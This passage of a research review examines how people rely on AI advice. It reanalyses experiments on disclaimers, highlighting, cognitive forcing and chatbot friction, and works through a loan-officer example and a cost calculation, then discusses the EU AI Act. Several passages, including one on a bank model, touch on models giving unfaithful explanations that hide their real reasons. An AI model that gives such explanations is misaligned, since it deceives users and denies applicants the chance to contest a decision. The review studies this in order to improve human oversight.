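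Suppose a loan officer and her bank's model disagree about 100 applications, so exactly one of them is right each time. Sixty applicants have a salary, and the model is right about 48 of them. The other 40 are self-employed, and the model is right about 12 of them. If the officer always follows the model, she makes 60 right decisions, and this is the baseline. Her best policy is to follow it for salaried applicants and overrule it for self-employed ones. She then makes 48 + 28 = 76 right decisions, and this is the benchmark.

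At first the officer follows the model 80 times, regardless of applicant type, and makes 56 right decisions on average. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model 80 times would do so for all the salaried applicants and 20 of the self-employed, and would make 68 right decisions. The officer's reliance loss is (76 − 68) ÷ 16 = 0.50, and her discrimination loss is (68 − 56) ÷ 16 = 0.75.

| Invented condition | Times she follows the model | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Correctness gap |
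|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80 | 32 | 56 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 points |
| General warning | 60 | 24 | 52 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 points |
| Targeted help | 60 | 17 | 66 | 0 | 0.63 | 29 points |

After a general warning, she follows the model 60 times, again regardless of applicant type. This is the ideal rate, so her reliance loss disappears, and she accepts fewer wrong recommendations. But she makes four more mistakes than before, because the model is usually right when they disagree. With targeted help, she also follows it 60 times, but 50 of those cases involve salaried applicants, and her decisions improve.

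The warning doubles the officer's discrimination loss even though she is no worse at telling cases apart. An ideal decision-maker gains more from choosing carefully with 40 chances to overrule the model than with 20, so the officer falls further short of that ideal. Because discrimination loss depends on more than skill, researchers should report the correctness gap beside it.

### Earlier experiments reanalysed

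Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI. Explanations did not improve their performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning would probably have helped these people little, even if it had perfectly corrected how often they followed the AI.

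In the second experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's, which is also a common form of cognitive forcing. They had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall rate of reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

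Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. In a task like this, interventions will tend to look helpful if they raise trust and harmful if they lower it, regardless of their effect on judgment.

These estimates of discrimination loss are probably too high. Every review or exam question is different, so we can't tell from the data how often the AI is right about identical ones. Guo and colleagues get around this in their main calculation by, in effect, telling the ideal decision-maker the correct answers, which sets a standard no real person could match. They report that a second method, which groups similar cases, supported their conclusions.

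### Disclaimers, highlighted words and missing answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three interventions for people receiving advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed results from 397. Each participant answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question without advice, saw the advice, and answered again. They earned small bonuses for accuracy. On the LSAT questions, right and wrong advice were equally common.

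One group saw plain advice, which consisted of a recommended answer and an explanation. The other three groups saw the same kind of advice with one change:

- A fixed disclaimer at the end reminded people to verify the information.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The advice left out the direct answer. For the LSAT, the model argued for an option without stating it, and for the jars, the advice stopped before the final calculation.

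The table covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as "right" if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as accepted if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

| Task and form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correctness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| LSAT, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
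| LSAT, highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| LSAT, no direct answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars, plain | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars, highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| Jars, no direct answer | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the LSAT questions, leaving out the answer and highlighting each clearly reduced overreliance. People also accepted right advice less often with these interventions, although those drops could be due to chance. The disclaimer was the only intervention with which people accepted right advice more often and wrong advice less often, and Bo and colleagues conclude that it improved appropriate reliance.

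The evidence that the disclaimer sharpened judgment is weak. The test used the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which can rise when people merely become warier. If the rates for plain advice had both fallen by 20 points, from 66% and 56% to 46% and 36%, the ratio would have risen from 1.18 to 1.28 with no change in the gap. The disclaimer's effect on the LSAT was also the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio. One such result could easily arise by chance, and it did not recur in the jar task.

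Leaving out the answer had a very different effect on the jar task. People had to finish a calculation to learn what the model recommended, and many probably didn't. They accepted correct and incorrect advice equally often. Even when Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the advice as acceptance, acceptance of correct advice fell from 91% to 67%, a clear increase in underreliance. Highlighting made people hesitate to adopt advice completely, and the share whose answers almost exactly matched correct advice fell from 47% to 30%.

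None of the interventions significantly changed how accurate people's final answers were. Across all groups, people got 36% of the LSAT questions right before seeing the model's advice and 46% after. They would have reached 62% if they had ended on the right answer whenever either their first answer or the model's was right.

Participants' confidence did not reliably show whether they had decided correctly. On the LSAT questions, it rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. When the groups were considered separately, this pattern was statistically clear only in the highlighting group. The disclaimer did better on one measure, since people who saw it gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice. For the jars, only the group without direct answers gained more confidence from right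 choices than from wrong ones.

Highlighting also led people to rate the model as less accurate and less helpful, and to report that its advice gave them less confidence. This looks more like lower trust than sharper judgment. The colours may have been hard to use because they showed the model's uncertainty about each word rather than about the claim. Participants knew that the colours stood for uncertainty, but not how the experimenters had calculated it.

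Spending more time did not improve people's judgment either. Bo and colleagues compared the time people spent on the advice with the time they had spent on their first answer. The disclaimer added little time, highlighting added significantly more, and leaving out the answer added the most, nearly doubling the relative time on the jars.

Participants saw the disclaimer on only four questions, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that never changes. Each task had two questions, so the results may also depend on which questions were used. All these results concern right and wrong advice. The experimenters controlled which answer the model argued for but did not compare faithful explanations with unfaithful ones.

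### Higher trust without better judgment

The same confusion can arise when an intervention raises trust. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave a verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, and some saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details.

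With explanations, people accepted right verdicts 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% without them. They accepted wrong verdicts 62.3% of the time, compared with 60.0%. Mishra and colleagues compared the two increases directly and found no significant difference, so the results do not establish that explanations helped people tell right from wrong. Only the increase for right verdicts was statistically significant on its own, but there were three times as many right verdicts as wrong ones, which made a small effect easier to detect among them.

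The additional verdicts raised the acceptance of right advice by 4.9 points and of wrong advice by 6.1, and both increases were significant. The effect appeared only for cars on which the two additional verdicts agreed, where acceptance of wrong advice rose from 62.5% to 75.0%. Participants seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although the experimenters had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether the other two agreed or not.

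People's decisions still improved, from 61.8% correct with neither addition to 66.9% with both. Most of this gain came from people accepting the model's verdicts more often. If acceptance had risen by 9 points for right and wrong verdicts alike, accuracy would have risen by 0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 points, close to the actual 5.1. Someone who accepted every verdict without looking at the car would have been right 75% of the time. Mishra and colleagues use the accuracy of the final decision as their main measure of appropriate reliance, but when a model is usually right, this accuracy rises whenever people accept its verdicts more often. They recognise this problem and conclude that neither addition helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

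The experiment did not test whether people can recognise unfaithful explanations, although its display could have misled participants about how the model worked. The experimenters obtained the three verdicts through separate requests to GPT-5.1, so a participant who assumed that the model had derived the overall verdict from the other two would have been mistaken.

### The interventions compared

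The table below gives changes in acceptance, in percentage points, from each experiment's own control condition. A dash means there is no comparable published figure. The tasks and controls differ too much for the table to rank the interventions.

| Intervention | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correctness gap (control → intervention) | Faithfulness varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
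| Cognitive forcing, choice of ingredient (Buçinca and colleagues) | −16 | – | – | No |
| Explanations adapted to trust, when trust was high (Srinivasan and Thomason) | −14 | – | – | No |
| Random number (He and colleagues) | −10 | −9 | 18 → 19 | No |
| Combined quality score (He and colleagues) | −15 | +3 | 18 → 36 | No |
| Disclaimer, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | −12 | +5 | 10 → 27 | No |
| Disclaimer, jars (Bo and colleagues) | −8 | −6 | 19 → 21 | No |
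| Highlighted words, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | −18 | −14 | 10 → 14 | No |
| Highlighted words, jars (Bo and colleagues) | −3 | 0 | 19 → 22 | No |
| No direct answer, LSAT (Bo and colleagues) | −19 | −8 | 10 → 21 | No |
| No direct answer, jars (Bo and colleagues) | −16 | −35 | 19 → 0 | No |
| Chatbot that corrects misreadings (Xuan and colleagues) | – | – | – | No |
| Arguments for and against (Palod and colleagues) | −7 | +7 | 6 → 21 | No |
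| Claims linked to calculations (Law and colleagues) | – | – | – | No |
| Explanations of car verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | +2 | +5 | 10 → 12 | No |
| Separate car verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | +6 | +5 | 12 → 11 | No |

The evidence for sharper judgment is strongest for the combined quality score, because He and colleagues compared it with the random number. Palod and colleagues found a similar pattern with arguments for and against an answer, but their experiment was so small that chance could explain it. Bo and colleagues found that the effect of leaving out the answer depended heavily on the task, widening the gap on the LSAT questions but eliminating it on the jar task.

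For cognitive forcing, the most important figure is missing: how often people accepted right ingredients. The published averages suggest that this rate fell by about 5 points, which would mean the gap between accepting right and wrong ingredients widened from about 8 points to 19. Some of the widening could come from people who ignored the advice. Lower trust is a less likely explanation, since reported trust averaged 3.7 out of 5 with forcing and 3.9 without, a difference that could be chance.

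The two rows without any figures do not mean that those interventions failed, only that neither experiment measured acceptance.

No experiment in the table compared faithful with unfaithful explanations, so these figures can't show whether an intervention makes trust track faithfulness. Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness but didn't test an intervention.

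## What the interventions cost and how that limits adoption

An intervention can improve people's judgment and still fail in practice because it takes too long, annoys them or makes them reject good advice. Researchers have measured these drawbacks in experiments on wrong answers and on writing. None of the studies below tested whether people detect unfaithful explanations, so they don't show whether an intervention makes trust track faithfulness.

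### Ratings of cognitive forcing

In their 2021 meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, a trade-off that later researchers often cite. After each half of the experiment, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, in short | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
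|---|---|---|---|
| I would like to use this system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| The task was difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Going by these averages, cognitive forcing seems to burden users little. People found the task no harder than with plain explanations. They liked and trusted the system slightly less, but both differences could be due to chance. Only the complexity ratings clearly differed. Ratings also did not differ significantly among the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show that the most effective design was the least popular.

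The evidence for the trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted the system more made fewer right decisions. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to the designs, but it could arise without any effect of design, because someone who trusts an AI will follow more of its advice, including the wrong advice, and will probably also enjoy using it. Another correlation fits this explanation. People who found the task difficult did worse when the AI was right and were better at picking the right ingredient when it was wrong, as we would expect if they did more of the work themselves.

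### Unequal benefits

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They used a four-item questionnaire to split participants into halves by need for cognition. Each cell below gives the result with plain explanations, then with forcing.

| Measure | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
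| Whole decision right, AI wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Whole decision right, all meals | 44% → 43% | 25% → 21% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would use often (1 to 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

The paper concludes that cognitive forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, and could therefore widen the gap between them and others. Its table supports this only weakly. Both groups became much better at choosing which ingredient to remove. On the whole decision, people who enjoy effortful thinking gained nine points and the others gained three. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the two gains differed. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the six-point difference at about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

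People with a high need for cognition rated the forcing designs significantly lower than the plain ones on liking and trust, while people with a low need for cognition showed no significant change. If this holds elsewhere, the people forcing helps most may turn it off when developers make it optional. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter designs for people with a low need for cognition, who seem to tolerate them.

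Ability may matter as well as motivation. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports that participants in the earlier experiment on partial explanations engaged with the forcing when they felt able to reason about the problem on their own, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Forcing would then help least with the questions where people most need help.

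### Time and effort

Some interventions add a fixed delay, such as the pauses of 10 to 30 seconds per decision in the earlier experiments. Displays can take less time, though Wang and colleagues' uncertainty ranges still added three seconds.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, found much larger costs in writing. They asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words. Participants wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six chatbots that the researchers had made harder to use:

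- One required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many words as the user had written.
- One made users draft their own response before it replied.
- One showed its reply only while users held down four keys.
- One hid its reply again after 15 seconds.
- One gave a single sentence at a time.
- One answered only with questions.

Participants took 3.15 minutes on average to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. Requiring a minimum prompt length added 3.41 minutes, more than doubling the time, and the chatbot that only asked questions added 2.96 minutes. All six designs took longer on average than writing without AI, which removes one of the main reasons for using a chatbot. Participants reported a higher workload with all six than with the ordinary chatbot.

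In return, participants felt more ownership of their text with every altered chatbot, and with most of them they remembered it better. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the one that only asked questions, and 0.88 without AI. Drafting a response first, which resembles the update design in the meal experiment, raised frustration less than a third as much as the minimum prompt length did, but it was the only design that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suspect that once people had contributed an idea, they could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose without much thought. The study measured involvement in writing and did not test whether people noticed mistakes.

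In their experiment on AI-written drafts, Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental effort between people who answered questions about the AI's plan and people who answered none. One likely reason is that participants already had to review long drafts, one of them based on 971 words of product reviews, so a brief question added little effort. Chen and Gero's participants, by contrast, faced the obstacle at every exchange in a task that normally took three minutes.

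Ghosh and colleagues compared effort and helpfulness but, unlike the meal experiment, not trust. Participants who did both exercises found them more mentally demanding than participants who only considered the AI's assumptions, but also rated them more helpful. According to the paper's summary, people found the hypothesis-testing exercise more helpful than the one about assumptions, but that difference was not significant. In the interviews, 10 of the 12 participants said they would want at least one of the exercises in everyday AI tools. They were talking to a researcher in a paid session, so actual demand is probably lower.

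A prompt that makes people think can also make work feel easier. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes an AI tool that asks people questions about a character they are interpreting and leaves the writing to them. Participants reported less mental burden and more motivation, and those who received the tool early seemed to find it easier to get started. In Chen and Gero's experiment, by contrast, one participant who had already settled on an argument wanted supporting facts and found the chatbot's questions frustrating. Such questions may help at the start of a task but get in the way later.

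### A break-even calculation

Whether an intervention is worth its cost depends on how much a mistake costs and how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an extra step takes 10 seconds per decision and makes users accept 5 percentage points fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Their time costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second, so the step costs $0.10 per decision. (All these figures are invented.)

> Break-even cost of a mistake = cost of the extra time ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × reduction in wrong answers accepted)

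If 20% of the AI's answers are wrong, the step prevents 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01 mistakes per decision, or one per 100 decisions. Those 100 decisions take an extra 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which costs $10. The step pays for itself if accepting a wrong answer costs more than $10.

| Invented example: AI answers that are wrong | Decisions per mistake prevented | Break-even cost of a mistake | Fall in right answers accepted that cancels the benefit |
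|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | $4 | 5 points |
| 20% | 100 | $10 | 1.25 points |
| 5% | 400 | $40 | 0.26 points |
| 1% | 2,000 | $200 | 0.05 points |

The step is harder to justify when the AI is more accurate. In several of the experiments in earlier sections, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so an intervention that looks worthwhile there may not be worthwhile with a more accurate product. A bad loan costs a bank thousands of dollars, which would justify the step in every row of the table, but a wrong film recommendation would not justify it in any of them.

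In the last column, rejecting a right answer counts as equally harmful as accepting a wrong one, and the figures leave out the time people spend. When the AI is right 95% of the time, even a tiny increase in underreliance cancels the benefit. Even in the meal experiment, where the AI was wrong more often, people's losses when it was right almost cancelled their gains when it was wrong.

The calculation also assumes that users who reject a wrong answer then find the right one. If only half of them do, the break-even cost doubles.

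Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In the invented example, if a system interrupted users only in cases where half its answers were wrong, the interruptions would be worthwhile once a mistake cost $4, even if only 5% of its answers overall were wrong. But the system would have to identify those cases reliably, and any errors it missed would reach users without the extra step.

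Nobody can yet do this calculation for unfaithful explanations, because no experiment has measured how much an intervention reduces users' acceptance of them. The harm can also fall on someone other than the organisation using the model. If a bank's model correctly refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, the bank loses nothing when its loan officer believes a false explanation, but the applicant loses the chance to contest the real reason. A bank that counts only its own losses would see little value in preventing this.

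### Whether the effects last

An intervention that works at first may stop working once users get used to it. De Jong points out that researchers have mostly tested reflective prompts in single sessions and measured the results immediately. After many repetitions, people may learn to answer a prompt without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated warnings. This is inferred from research on warning fatigue, not from measurements of AI prompts.

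Chen and Gero's participants found ways around the obstacles within a session of about an hour. One padded requests with long strings of repeated letters to reach the minimum length, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. Longer prompts therefore didn't necessarily mean that users had thought more.

Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study were more willing. They had to consider the assumptions behind only one step of each plan but on average considered several, which the researchers take as a sign of real engagement. However, the participants knew that high-quality feedback could earn them a bonus. An employee who sees the same question dozens of times a week has less reason to keep engaging with it.

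Fading effects would change the break-even calculation. Suppose that, after a month, users of the AI with 20% wrong answers click through the step in three seconds, and it reduces their acceptance of wrong answers by only one percentage point. The step would then feel less intrusive, but it would cost $0.03 per decision and prevent one mistake in 500 decisions, so it would break even only if a mistake cost $15, up from $10.

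Researchers have followed AI users for longer periods, but they did not test whether a forcing function or a displayed score keeps working, or whether users come to recognise unfaithful explanations. De Jong describes these as studies of trust, reliance and the use of feedback over time. De Jong cites work by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system over time while recognising its imperfections. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players' use of AI feedback and found that how players chose to engage with it determined whether they improved or stagnated.

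De Jong also worries that, even if the prompts work, professionals may come to reflect only when prompted, which would leave them worse off if their employer changed the tool. *Stop Writing for Me* offers some evidence for the opposite. After the researchers removed the AI, participants reported that they tended to recall its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions. However, the average rating was 4.87 out of 7, not far above the midpoint, and it was self-reported. Testing the paper's claim of a lasting habit would require measuring participants' behaviour later.

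### Why developers might not adopt them

Users notice at once that a tool is slow, but they may never learn how many wrong answers it helped them reject. This gives developers a reason to leave out steps that slow users down. Buçinca and colleagues warn that people may resist systems with cognitive forcing, and de Jong adds that organisations will feel pressure to choose a faster rival that offers the same help. Many workplaces also set productivity targets, so a professional who makes dozens of decisions a day cannot easily justify pausing before each one, even if fewer mistakes would make up for the lost time.

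Developers have less reason to resist interventions that raise trust, such as the colour-coded text that users liked in earlier experiments. But if developers choose designs by asking users which they trust or prefer, they could adopt one that reassures people without helping them judge, and discard one that works. Bo and colleagues' highlighting made users less likely to accept wrong advice on law-school questions, but users also rated the model as less helpful.

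Common chatbot features, such as general disclaimers, links to sources, reasoning summaries and plans, mostly avoid slowing users down, but none of them indicates whether an explanation is faithful. Some products offer friction as an option. Chen and Gero cite ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025 to take users through problems step by step instead of just giving the answer. They see it as a sign of interest in obstacles that users can switch on and off, and some of their own participants asked for that control. Optional friction suits students who want to learn, but it does much less for users who don't suspect that an explanation might be misleading, because they have no reason to switch it on.

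Regulation could change these incentives by applying the same duty to every competitor. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act generally treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so Article 14 would cover the bank's model.

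Awareness is a modest requirement, however. Article 14 doesn't limit how many wrong answers a loan officer may accept, or require the provider to measure whether explanations are faithful. A provider might try to meet the duty with a training course and a written warning, which take little time per decision. In the experiments described earlier, such general warnings often changed people's trust very little.
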